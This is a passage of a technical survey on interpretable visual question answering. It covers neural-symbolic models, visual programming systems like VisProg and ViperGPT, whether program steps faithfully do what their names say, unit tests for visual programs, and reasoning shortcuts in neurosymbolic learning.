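Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, used a stricter test, counting a program as correct only if it matched the reference program exactly. Their model treats the program as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the data doesn't show and the model has to infer. With i for the image, x for the question, z for the program and a for the answer, the model is

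$$p(x, z, a \mid i) = p(z)\; p(x \mid z)\; p(a \mid z, i)$$

The middle factor is the probability of the question given the program, so training favours programs from which a network could reconstruct the question. A program that left out "red" would score badly because the original question would be hard to recover from it. The model can therefore learn something about programs even from questions that come without a program.

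Vedantam and colleagues gave the model programs for 1,000 CLEVR questions, about one in 700. It then predicted 93.9% of programs exactly, compared with 63.1% for a version of IEP trained on the same number of programs. It answered 95.5% of questions correctly, compared with 79.4% for IEP. These are averages over the best 15 of 20 runs, and program accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of 8.7 points for the new model. Exact matching can also undercount correct programs, since two programs can be written differently and mean the same thing.

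The paper supports two further claims only with examples. The first is that, given an image and the answer "yes", the model can suggest several mutually consistent programs that would lead to that answer. The second is that the programs change accordingly if the user changes the answer to "no". Even the measured result covers only the text of the program. In this model, as in IEP, a step such as "find green" is a small neural network, so matching the reference program can't show that the network finds green things.

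### Programs that call other models

NS-VQA and NS-CL were designed around a small vocabulary of shapes, colours and relations. To answer questions about photographs, later researchers had a large language model write the program and used existing vision models to carry out its steps. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, a system that gives OpenAI's GPT-3 a few example instructions paired with hand-written programs, followed by a new instruction. GPT-3 writes a program for the new instruction without seeing the image. The program can use 20 modules, including a face detector, an image cropper and ViLT, a model that answers questions about pictures.

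For the question about the truck, VisProg first locates the people wearing helmets and crops the image to the area on one side of them. It then uses ViLT to check whether the crop contains a small truck, and a line of code converts ViLT's answer into "left" or "right". Every module also produces a piece of a web page showing its inputs and outputs. VisProg joins these pieces into what Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale, so the user can see the crop and ViLT's answer.

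VisProg's trace is coarser than NS-VQA's. NS-VQA lets the user look up the colour of a single cube, whereas VisProg sends the question "is there a small truck?" to an opaque model that could have tried to answer the original question by itself. VisProg splits one large opaque decision into several smaller ones, which helps if those are easier to check. They often are when the user can look at the cropped image.

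ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) works similarly but writes unrestricted Python. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, receives descriptions of the available functions and writes a program that calls them. One example question is how many muffins each child in a photograph can have for it to be fair. The program finds eight muffins and two children, divides, and answers 4.

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", but they don't test this. The guarantee holds for the code but not for the neural detector that found the muffins and the children. The same is true of Stein and colleagues' similar claim.

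Surís and colleagues measured how much ViperGPT's results depend on each module. They replaced one module at a time with a default that carries no information, so that "find", for example, returned the whole image. They then ran the same programs and recorded how much worse ViperGPT became at locating the object that a phrase describes. Vision modules and Python functions were about equally important. This is evidence that the modules contribute to the results on average, but a module that matters overall can still give a wrong output in the trace a user is reading. The researchers considered it impractical to check the intermediate outputs directly, because nobody had labelled them.

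### Using traces to find errors

Gupta and Kembhavi inspected the traces of about 100 samples for each of four tasks and sorted the errors by cause. On GQA, wrong programs were the leading cause and affected 16% of the samples, though with a sample of 100 the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 24%. The remedy was to give GPT-3 more example programs similar to the ones it was getting wrong. On a second task, which involved checking statements about pairs of photographs, ViLT caused the most errors, and they estimated that a better model could raise accuracy by up to 24 points. A developer who knew only the overall scores couldn't have told which remedy to try for each task.

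Three years later, in December 2025, Wan, Wu and colleagues reported a similar analysis of VisProg in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, using DeepSeek-V3, a newer language model, to write the programs. They inspected 100 examples from each of three datasets, including GQA, and found very few wrong programs. Most errors now came from the vision models.

The most likely explanation is that language models had become much better at writing short programs. But the two analyses aren't a controlled comparison, because the vision models also differed. Wan and colleagues also put errors with other causes in a separate group, including answers that were synonyms of the reference answer. Both teams sorted the errors by hand, which requires judgement. For example, if a program sends a vision model an oddly worded question and gets a wrong answer, a reviewer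 could attribute the error to either the program or the vision model.

In one of Wan and colleagues' examples of such an error, the question was whether a picture contained a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program found both objects, cropped the image around each and queried a vision model about the material. For the laptop, the model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, and VisProg passed on only the "no". This made the final answer wrong even though the program was correct.

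Their remedy is to keep the probabilities, much as DeepProbLog does for pairs of digits. If the detector proposes several possible crops, the probability of a reply r becomes

$$p(r) = \sum_k p(r \mid \text{crop } k)\; p(\text{crop } k)$$

so the correct final answer can be used to train the vision models inside the program, without labels for the intermediate replies. After training, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 for the laptop. On GQA, the training raised VisProg's accuracy by between 1.7 and 3.7 points in different experiments.

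Gupta and Kembhavi also examined whether traces can help a user get better results without changing the system. They tested this on two tasks, labelling people and objects in photographs by name and editing images. After inspecting the traces of failures, someone reworded the instructions. For example, "CEO of IBM" became "most recent CEO of IBM", and "item" became "kitchen appliance", which the object detector handled better. The F1 score for labelling, which accounts for both missed and false labels, rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and the share of correct edits rose from 59.8% to 66.4%.

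The study measured an improvement but didn't isolate the effect of the traces. The main text describes no participants, and no comparison group reworded the instructions after seeing only the wrong results. A person who saw a former chief executive's name on a photograph might well have thought of adding "most recent" without seeing a trace. The scores also come from the corrected instructions themselves, so they don't show whether users learn to write better instructions for new images.

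### Explaining another model's answer

*Explainable Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering via Logic-Based Reasoning* (Eiter, Hadl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the step-by-step program with logical rules. It uses answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and a solver works out which conclusions are consistent with them. A large language model translates the question into symbols, and the system represents the image as a scene graph, which lists the objects, their properties and the relations between them. The solver then uses the rules to derive the answer from both. The system is "zero-shot", meaning its neural networks get no extra training for the task.

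Researchers in logic programming had already built tools for explaining such derivations, and Eiter and colleagues use one to show why their system gave an answer and where it went wrong. They present this as a demonstration of how the method fosters trust.

They also use the system to explain answers from more opaque models, by feeding a model's answer into the rules. If an ordinary vision-language model answers that the truck is on the left, for example, the rules might support this with a scene graph that contains a truck, a group of people with helmets and the relation "left of" between them. This is a reason to believe the answer, but the model may have reached it in another way, which is also a problem with rules extracted from a network. The explanation may be more useful as a check, since an answer that the rules can't support is worth re-examining.

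### What a trace costs in accuracy

On CLEVR, NS-VQA provided a trace without losing accuracy. It scored 99.8%, slightly better than the 98.9% of MAC, a strong network without explicit programs. On GQA's photographs, the results are mixed. In the table below, "asked directly" means that the vision-language model received the whole question. Each row compares two systems fairly, but scores from different rows may not be comparable because Gupta and Kembhavi used only a subset of GQA.

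| Source | With a program | Accuracy | Without a program | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kembhavi | VisProg using ViLT | 50.5% | ViLT asked directly | 47.8% |
| Surís and colleagues | ViperGPT using BLIP-2 | 48.1% | BLIP-2 asked directly | 44.7% |
| Wan and colleagues | VisProg using InternVL1.5 | 56.3% | InternVL1.5 asked directly | 63.2% |
| Wan and colleagues | The same, trained on GQA | 58.0% | The same, trained on GQA | 64.6% |

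The first two rows suggest that splitting up a question helped the weaker vision models of 2022 and 2023. ViperGPT still scored far below the best model trained specifically for GQA, which scored 72.1%. VisProg's 50.5% came from a vote among five runs with different example programs, so a user would have had up to five traces for one answer. A single run with hand-picked examples scored 50.0%.

With InternVL1.5, using the program lowered the score by 6.9 points. A more capable model needs less help splitting up a question, and each step of the program can lose information. For example, a crop removes the surroundings, and the program passes on only the most likely answer. If a program has three steps and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time. Newer vision models alone didn't close the gap. When Wan and colleagues put a newer object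 detector and InternVL3 into VisProg, the system scored 56.2% before they applied their training method.

The loss in accuracy was smaller on Open Images, another set of questions about photographs, where VisProg scored 40.6% and InternVL1.5 alone scored 41.0%. After training on GQA only, VisProg outscored the directly trained model on Open Images, 44.7% to 42.7%. Wan and colleagues think this is because simple sub-questions, such as what a person is wearing, vary little between datasets, even when the full questions look very different.

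For a user with 1,000 GQA questions, the gap in the third row means 563 correct answers with traces or 632 without. To close that gap, the user would have to find and correct 69 of the 437 wrong answers, about one in six, without spoiling any right ones. Wan and colleagues didn't test whether people can do this. It seems feasible when the program has cropped the wrong part of the picture, but less so when a vision model has given a wrong one-word reply about the right part. The user can check that reply only by looking at the picture, and could often then answer the question without the system. A developer can use traces to look for the weakest module without correcting any individual answers.

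The user could also take the direct answer and keep the program's trace beside it. That would recover the lost accuracy, and a disagreement between the two would be a useful warning, but the trace would not show where the direct answer came from.

These experiments used a version of InternVL1.5 with about two billion weights, so the 6.9-point gap is a poor guide to the gap for the largest models of 2026. A stronger model would probably do better when asked directly, but a program could also call that model for its individual steps, so the gap could widen or narrow.

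## Whether the steps of a visual program do what their names say

A user can find the faulty step in a trace only if each step does the job its name describes. In NS-VQA, every step does its named job because it is ordinary code. For example, filter_color[red] is a piece of Python that keeps the rows marked "red". In a neural module network, the design that IEP uses, each step is itself a trained network and may not have learned the job the designer named it for.

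### How one step takes over another's work

A neural module network has a parser, which turns a sentence into a program, and an executor, which runs the program's modules in order. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, studied such networks on NLVR2, a dataset in which the system sees two photographs and has to decide whether a sentence about them is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

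`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The find module should return every dog, and the filter module should keep the black ones. The sentence is true if the two counts are equal. In practice, an object detector first proposes 36 boxes in each photograph. Each module then gives every box a probability of belonging to its result.

Training adjusts the modules according to whether the final answer is right, without labels showing which boxes contain dogs. Suppose the sentence is "There are two black dogs" and the photographs show two black dogs and a white one. If the modules work as intended, `find` returns all three dogs, `filter` removes the white one, and the count is 2. But if `find` returns only the black dogs and `filter` removes nothing, the count is still 2, so training does not favor the intended version.

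In the second version, the trace would show find[dogs] missing a dog. This would look like a detection error, but the module has done the filtering as well as the finding. If the system later gave a wrong answer about black dogs, a developer couldn't tell whether to repair find or filter.

This shortcut should fail on "All the dogs are black", because if find returns only black dogs, both counts are the same and the program always answers "true". Yet in one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, a network correctly answered "false" even though find had missed one of the dogs. A later module had presumably compensated for the mistake, which is possible when the counting module is a flexible network.

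### Comparing each step with labelled boxes

Earlier researchers had mostly judged modules from a few examples, although Hu and colleagues had tested in 2018 whether people could detect a model's failures from its module outputs. Subramanian and colleagues evaluated the modules systematically. Experts drew the boxes that each module in the program should return for 536 NLVR2 examples. The researchers also gave the network the correct programs, so any error had to come from the modules and not the parser.

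The drawn boxes never line up exactly with the detector's boxes, so the scoring needs a matching rule. A detector box matches a drawn box if their intersection over union is above 0.5, and a module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. Precision and recall are then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{selected boxes that match a drawn box}}{\text{all selected boxes}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{drawn boxes that match a selected box}}{\text{all drawn boxes}}$$

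Suppose an expert has drawn boxes around two dogs and the `find` step selects four boxes. Two closely fit the first dog, and the other two are on a sofa. Precision is 2/4, and recall is 1/2 because the second dog has no match. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is also 0.5. Subramanian and colleagues computed F1 for each example and averaged the results.

Even perfect modules would score only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box. The table shows how far the actual modules fell short. The versions differ in how they count and in two changes to training, which the next part explains.

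| Version of the network | Accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, find | F1, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph counter, context hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Graph counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

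The most accurate version had by far the least meaningful steps. It scored 71.2%, close to the 71.7% of LXMERT, the ordinary network on which the researchers built their modules. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have concluded that the program had been made readable with almost no loss of accuracy. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the counter still produced the right number, three.

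These F1 scores depend a good deal on the scoring method. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples instead of averaging, the flexible version still scored 0.11, with a precision of only 0.07, and the best version scored 0.38. When they stopped penalising modules for selecting boxes that overlapped the right object too loosely to match, the flexible version scored 0.25 and the best version 0.62. The best version scored well above the flexible one each time, but it's hard to say how good its steps are in absolute terms.

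The paper calls its measure "module-wise faithfulness". Jacovi and Goldberg warned against judging faithfulness by comparison with human explanations. This measure uses human annotations, but they don't explain how the annotators would judge the sentence. A program that contains find[dogs] implies that this step returns the dogs, and the boxes the annotators drew test whether it does. A low score therefore means that the program misdescribes the computation. A high score is weaker evidence, because a flexible counter could receive the right boxes and still use something else about them to reach its number.

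### Three ways to keep the steps honest

The flexible counter in the table's first row receives a blend of the boxes' visual features, weighted by the probabilities from the earlier modules. It can learn to recognise black dogs by itself, in which case the find and filter modules get little useful correction during training. A counter that only adds up probabilities can't do this. Its count can be right only if the probabilities are, so each counting error indicates how to adjust the earlier modules.

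Simply adding the boxes' probabilities can also overcount. The detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for one dog, and the sum counts each of them. Twenty boxes that each have a 5% probability of containing a dog also add one to the count, even if there is no dog. The graph counter learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore doubtful ones. It has fewer than 300 adjustable parameters and doesn't receive the visual features, so it can't do the find module's job.

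A simple counter doesn't stop the find module from taking over the filter module's work, since the count of black dogs comes out the same. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues pretrained both modules on GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?", whose intermediate results are labelled. They added a penalty whenever a module gave a labelled box the wrong probability. This is concept supervision, but the labels come from another dataset, so nobody had to label NLVR2 for training.

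The remaining remedy blanks out every word except the ones a module is supposed to use. Without it, find can pick up the colour because modern language networks represent each word in a way that depends on the rest of the sentence, so the numbers for "dogs" in "black dogs" can also carry "black". In one example, find[llamas] had selected no llamas, apparently because the sentence also contained the word "eating" and none of the llamas in the picture were eating. With the other words hidden, the module found the llamas.

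Compared with the flexible counter, the graph counter with both training changes raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, or 25 fewer right answers per 1,000 sentences. The steps matched their names much better, but F1 was still only about half the attainable 0.89. The best version's score also varied widely between objects. It was 0.71 for find[dogs] and 0.05 for safety pins. Dogs are common in NLVR2, so a trace is least reliable for the unusual objects that a user might most want to check.

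### The same problem in text, and what it does to generalisation

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the study on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages, many of which require arithmetic or comparison. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, find[touchdown] should mark every touchdown and find-max-num should pick the longest. Each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. If the correct output consists of the passages of text S₁ to S_N, the module's score is

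$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \left( \sum_{j \in S_i} p_j \right)$$

and lower is better. With two touchdowns, a find module that gives each of them 0.5 scores 1.39, the best possible result. If it gives 0.98 to the longer one and 0.01 to the other, it scores 4.6. It has already done the job of find-max-num, and the score penalises it for that.

Without labels for the modules, the average score on 215 annotated questions was 11.2 (lower is better). Adding labels, generated by simple rules, for the modules that pick out numbers and dates improved the score to 6.5. The find module improved from 13.7 to 7.6 although it had no labels of its own. F1 on DROP was 65.7 with the labels and 65.3 without them, so improving the steps doesn't always reduce accuracy.

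Another module, extract-answer, predicts the answer directly from the passage. A program can consist of this step alone, in which case its trace doesn't show how the model reached the answer. In a version trained without example programs, removing the module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced question performance from 63.5 to 60.8. The module was evidently answering some questions that the other modules couldn't handle.

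On NLVR2, networks whose steps did their proper jobs more faithfully didn't generalise better to new combinations of steps. The researchers tested this by training on short programs and testing on longer ones, by training with at most one filter and testing with two or more, and by keeping two kinds of module apart in training and combining them in the test. The version with the flexible counter, which had the lowest faithfulness, tended to do best.

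On DROP the result was the opposite. The network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and was tested on minimums and "less than". Labels for the modules raised its F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. A likely reason is that, without labels, a find module can learn to return only the longest touchdown, which is useless when the question asks for the shortest.

The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. On DROP, the researchers changed only the labels. On NLVR2, they compared networks with different counters, and a flexible counter may handle unfamiliar programs better because it can correct the mistakes of earlier modules. The DROP test also used a new operation that depends directly on the output of find, so errors there did a lot of harm. Faithful steps don't guarantee generalisation, but they can improve it greatly when a new question reuses an old step for a new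 purpose.

### Right answers from wrong programs

Systems like VisProg and ViperGPT avoid much of this problem because their steps call existing vision models that are not trained together on the final answers. When a program calls a detector to find dogs, the only text the detector receives is the word "dogs", which has the same effect as hiding the context. But the language model that writes the program can choose the wrong steps, and the program may still give the right answer.

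*Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often this happens. Experienced Python programmers judged the code of programs that had answered GQA questions correctly. According to the abstract, 33% of these programs were incorrect. The introduction instead gives 33% as the share that was correct, but this is probably a slip. It also reports that 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of the total, needed significant rewriting, which means about a third were incorrect.

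Later, the paper gives even milder figures for 100 programs, with 77% "fully correct" and 14% incorrect. According to the supplement to *ViUniT* (2025), the conference version of the paper, two programmers graded each program from 0 (correct) to 3 (irrelevant). "Fully correct" included programs with a grade of 1, whose code answered the question but had some issues. So between one in seven and one in three right answers came from faulty programs, depending on what counts as faulty. The graders also disagreed often, with an agreement score of 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

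The remedy borrows from software engineering, where a unit test runs a piece of code on an input with a known answer. The method, ViUniT, creates such inputs for visual programs:

1. A language model reads the question and writes short descriptions of possible images, each with the answer that the question should have for that image.
2. A selection step picks a varied set of descriptions that covers the different possible answers.
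3. An image generator turns the chosen descriptions into pictures.
4. The system runs several candidate programs on the pictures and keeps the one with the most right answers.

One question in the supplement is whether a picture contains any plastic tables. A candidate program searches for "plastic" and for "table" and answers "yes" if it finds either, so it would also answer "yes" for a wooden table. On a picture with a plastic table, it gives the right answer for the wrong reason. It answered "yes" for all five test pictures, which was correct for three. Another candidate searched for "plastic table", which looks reasonable as code, but it also answered "yes" for all five, presumably because the detector matched other tables too. The test results therefore depend on both the program and the vision models it calls.

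The winning program finds the tables and then checks whether they are plastic. It passed all five tests even though the code as printed contains a mistake. For each table, it checks the whole picture instead of that table. A user who read the trace would see what looks like a separate check of each table, which never took place.

With five candidate programs and five tests per question, the share of fully correct programs among those that gave right answers rose from 77% to 86%, and the share of incorrect ones fell from 14% to 5%. The paper's claim that tests reduce right answers for wrong reasons by 40% probably refers to the fall from 23% to 14% in programs that weren't fully correct. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the sample was 100 and the graders disagreed so much. With tests, the most common problem changed from faulty logic to missing safety checks, such as checking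 that a list isn't empty before taking its first item.

Three annotators judged 300 tests and found that, on average, 75% of the tests had the right answer for the picture, with 68% for GQA. The most common fault was an object that the image generator had left out. A correct program can therefore fail tests, and ViUniT compares candidate programs instead of requiring a perfect score.

ViUniT's gains in accuracy are weaker evidence about the quality of the steps. With CodeLlama-7B, a small model for writing code, ViUniT raised accuracy on GQA from 36.0% for a single program to 49.3%, while a vote among five programs scored 42.5%. These scores count a program that crashes as wrong. When the system instead put the question directly to a vision model after a crash, the vote scored 49.1% and ViUniT stayed at 49.3%. For this model and dataset, nearly all of ViUniT's advantage over voting came from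 avoiding crashes.

Faulty programs that give right answers can also mislead methods that learn from programs. *VDebugger* (2024) trains a model to find and fix errors in visual programs. The researchers treated every program with the right answer as correct, then damaged parts of it to make incorrect versions. If between a seventh and a third of the "correct" programs were already faulty, the model would have learned to leave some faults alone. Panagopoulou and colleagues train the language model that writes the programs by rewarding it when its programs pass unit tests. Compared with rewarding it for right answers, this raised average accuracy by 1.3 points and, for one of two models, cut the share of programs that crashed from 11.7% to 4.7%.

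### Checks on the output, the code and the steps

Other researchers check less than a program's full logic, which takes less work. *PropTest* (2024) has a language model write tests for properties that the answer should have, such as being a colour if the question asks for one. That test catches a program that returns "yes" or a list of boxes. Such tests would not catch the program that accepts any table as a plastic one, because "yes" is the right kind of answer to that question. Panagopoulou and colleagues make the same objection.

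*VIRO* (2026) checks a program before running it. Its language model may use only a fixed set of operations whose results the system can verify, and a validator looks for undefined variables and a missing or misplaced final result. If the validator finds a fault, it sends feedback to the language model, which tries again. ViperGPT checks only that the code is valid Python, so an undefined variable causes a failure once the program is running. VIRO's checks make a trace more likely to be complete, but a program can pass them all and still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

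Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, label each step of a program separately. Their system runs the program block by block and gives every block three labels:

- "Relevance" records whether the block ran without an error.
- "Logic" records whether it passed an extended version of PropTest's checks, including test cases for operations such as AND and OR.
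- "Attribute" records whether other models agree with what the vision model reported, so that calling a Labrador a cat would count as an error.

The system then rewrites the steps in ordinary language and uses the labels to train a model that judges the reasoning of vision-language models.

The labels were 83% similar to labels that people assigned, which is encouraging for an automatic method. But they measure less than their names imply. A block can run without an error and still be irrelevant to the question, and a test case can confirm that an OR step computes OR correctly without showing that the program should have used AND. Cross-checking with other models also misses mistakes that all the models make.

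Even strong models of the time had difficulty judging steps. On 5,509 steps, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the "relevance" label 82.2% of the time, but only 54.7% for "logic" and 56.8% for "attribute". If right and wrong steps were equally common, guessing would score 50%. The best model that Gao and colleagues trained to judge steps reached 61.0% for "logic" and 58.9% for "attribute". Some of the mismatches may be due to errors in the labels, but asking another model whether each step of a trace is right could not replace testing the steps.

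### When the program is right and a step fails

Better language models have made wrong programs less common. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) found that the programs GPT-4o wrote for ViperGPT were logically correct, while CodeLlama-13B's were wrong on two of the tasks. ViUniT's figures come from smaller models of the CodeLlama generation, so they probably overstate how often a system built today would write a wrong program. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* also found that the object detector's errors accumulate over the steps of a correct program, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that most of VisProg's errors now come from the vision models.

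In *GeoScope*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested one such step, counting, by asking eight openly available vision-language models to count the vehicles, ships or storage tanks in crops of aerial photographs. Most of the models counted reliably only up to about five objects. Above that, they undercounted by increasing amounts, and one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, often gave round numbers, such as 10 for a crop with 33 small vehicles. In a trace, this step would read "count: 10", and a user who couldn't easily count the vehicles would have no reason to doubt it.

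GeoScope, the paper's question-answering system, uses this measurement to decide when to trust the step. If the model counts more than five objects, the program splits the picture into parts, counts the objects in each part and adds up the results. For the crop with 33 vehicles, this method counted 30. Splitting every picture would cause overcounting, because the model finds one or two objects on average in a part that contains none.

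Qwen3-VL-8B also gave the wrong direction between two objects in about a third of questions, even when boxes marked both objects in the picture. GeoScope has the model locate the objects, then calculates the direction from the coordinates of their boxes. The direction step therefore does what its name says, and a user can check the result by looking at the two boxes. On XLRS-Bench, a set of questions about very large aerial images, the whole method raised the model's accuracy by 16.3 points for counting within a region and 10.5 points for spatial relations.

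Wan and colleagues train the vision models inside the program on final answers. A model trained this way could learn to give wrong replies that happen to produce right answers, as the modules of Subramanian and colleagues did. VisProg's design partly protects against this, because each vision model receives only its own sub-question and fixed code combines the replies. Researchers could check for the problem by comparing the replies at a sample of steps with expert labels, like the boxes drawn for NLVR2.

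## Whether learned symbols mean what their labels say

In the module networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested, steps did not do the jobs they were named for, partly because several were trained at once and could take over each other's work. A fixed program like DeepProbLog's prevents this, but the network that supplies its symbols can still give them unintended meanings. If the answers are still right, the system has learned a reasoning shortcut. In Marra and colleagues' example, a network labeled every digit 0 because it had no known sums to learn from. Shortcuts also arise when every training example has a correct answer.

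### Two meanings that fit every label

Suppose a network is given pairs of images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. Each pair is labeled only with the XOR of its digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network assigns the symbol 0 or 1 to each image separately, and a fixed rule computes the XOR of the two symbols. The network can map the two kinds of image to symbols in four ways. The table shows the rule's output under each mapping for the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and its output if it computed the sum instead.

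| Reads a 0 as | Reads a 1 as | XOR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The top row shows the correct reading, so its outputs are also the labels. XOR labels rule out the two constant readings, which never output 1, but a network that swaps the digits still gets every output right. Its trace for a 0 followed by a 1 would be "1 XOR 0 = 1", where the logic is valid but both digits are misread. If the labels are sums, only the correct reading fits.

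Statisticians would call the XOR case a failure of identification, meaning that more than one answer fits the data perfectly. Adding more pairs wouldn't help, because the swapped network would get them right too. Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts can persist even if the rule is correct, the labels contain no errors and the training data cover every combination of concepts.

Having the network read each image separately greatly reduces the number of shortcuts. A network that takes in both images at once could output any pair of symbols for any pair of digits, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. Sixteen of them fit the XOR labels, and only one of those is correct, so there are 15 shortcuts instead of one. Even sum labels would leave three, because the network could swap the two symbols for (0, 1), for (1, 0), or for both.

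If the digit adder from DeepProbLog reads each image separately and trains on all pairs, it can get every sum right only by reading the digits correctly. Two images of a 3 have the label 6, so a network that reads both alike must read each as a 3. The same is true of every other digit. But if the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would leave only the correct reading of all four digits.

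### When a pedestrian counts as a red light

In the driving task, the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Because the rule requires the same action for both, a network can report a red light whenever either is present, and the car will still stop when it should. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, the car correctly stops, but the trace gives a red light as the reason, which would mislead an accident investigator.

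The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts with another rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. With the faulty detector, the ambulance would also drive on when pedestrians are in the road. Formal verification has a similar problem. An engineer might prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, but if the proof relies on a detector that has learned the wrong concept of a pedestrian, it gives little assurance that the car will stop for real ones.

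A shortcut doesn't matter to a user who only wants correct answers on familiar data, because it affects neither the accuracy nor the guarantee that the model obeys the rule. It causes problems when people interpret the concepts or use them for something else.

### Counting the alternatives

To find out how many shortcuts a task allows, Marconato and colleagues describe each possible reading as a concept remapping. This is a function α that takes the true concepts g in an image and returns the concepts that the network reports. If β is the rule that turns concepts into an answer, then

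$$\text{number of shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\} - 1$$

The sum adds 1 for every remapping that always leads to the right answer, and the final −1 removes the correct one. This counts only shortcuts that always report the same concepts for the same true ones. If the network can learn any remapping and the training data cover all combinations of concepts, each answer shared by M combinations contributes a factor of Mᴹ to the sum. In the driving task, "go" has one combination (no pedestrian and no red light) and "stop" has three, so the sum is 1 × 3³ = 27, and 26 of these remappings are shortcuts.

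The formula also suggests three ways to reduce shortcuts. A more specific rule leaves fewer remappings that fit. If the label were 2 × red light + pedestrian, each of the four combinations would have its own label and no shortcut would remain. More varied training data, like the extra sums above, add conditions that a remapping must meet. An architecture that processes each object separately limits the network to fewer remappings.

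Changing the training objective can also help. For example, a designer can require the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts. This penalises a network that labels both 2s and 5s as 4, because that label doesn't determine which digit to draw. But it doesn't penalise the XOR swap, because a network that consistently labels 0s as 1 and 1s as 0 can still draw the right digit.

If the count is zero, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts, provided three assumptions hold. The image must determine the concepts, and the concepts must determine the answer. The reasoning layer must also be less confident about a blend of two concept combinations with different answers than about the combinations themselves. Probabilistic layers like DeepProbLog's meet this last condition.

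Real networks don't fit perfectly, and Marconato and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that allows for this. It applies when one network reads each of k inputs separately and k copies of one symbol always give a different answer from k copies of any other. Sums meet this condition, but XOR doesn't, because 0 XOR 0 equals 1 XOR 1. When the condition holds, the concept error is at most on the order of the answer error to the power 1/k. Ignoring constant factors, an answer error of 1% allows a concept error of about 10% with two inputs and 40% with five. These are worst cases, but they show that a good score on long sums can guarantee little about the individual digits.

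### Checking the rules before training

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question as a constraint problem that a solver can work on before a network is trained. In the paper's first example, a network has to assign the digits 0 to 3 to four kinds of image. The constraints require only that the digits assigned to images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that those assigned to images of 1 and 2 do too. If each kind of image gets a different digit, eight assignments satisfy both constraints.

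Telling the system that images of a 1 mean 1 leaves two possible assignments. (The paper says four, which is correct only if different kinds of image may share a digit.) Labelling images of the 0 or the 3 as well leaves only one. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of competing assignments. In the worst case, the designer may have to label every kind of image whose meaning is in doubt.

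Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, swapping two symbols in a valid assignment always makes it invalid. This gives a quick check for shortcuts, but a task can pass it and still have them. Suppose three kinds of image stand for positions 0, 1 and 2 on a circle, and the rules require only that each is one step after the previous one. Swapping two positions breaks a rule, but moving all three along by one or two steps doesn't, so the check misses two shortcuts.

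Their solver-based method searches for every valid assignment and can add constraints until only the intended one remains. The search can be slow for large tasks. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

Much of their theory assumes that a neural network uses every symbol exactly once, which isn't guaranteed. One example uses the digits 0 to 4 with the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Under the assumption, only the correct reading fits. Without it, a network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and still get every sum right. The method can also search without the assumption, and a designer who wants assurance about a real network should probably use that setting.

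### Concept scores on rsbench

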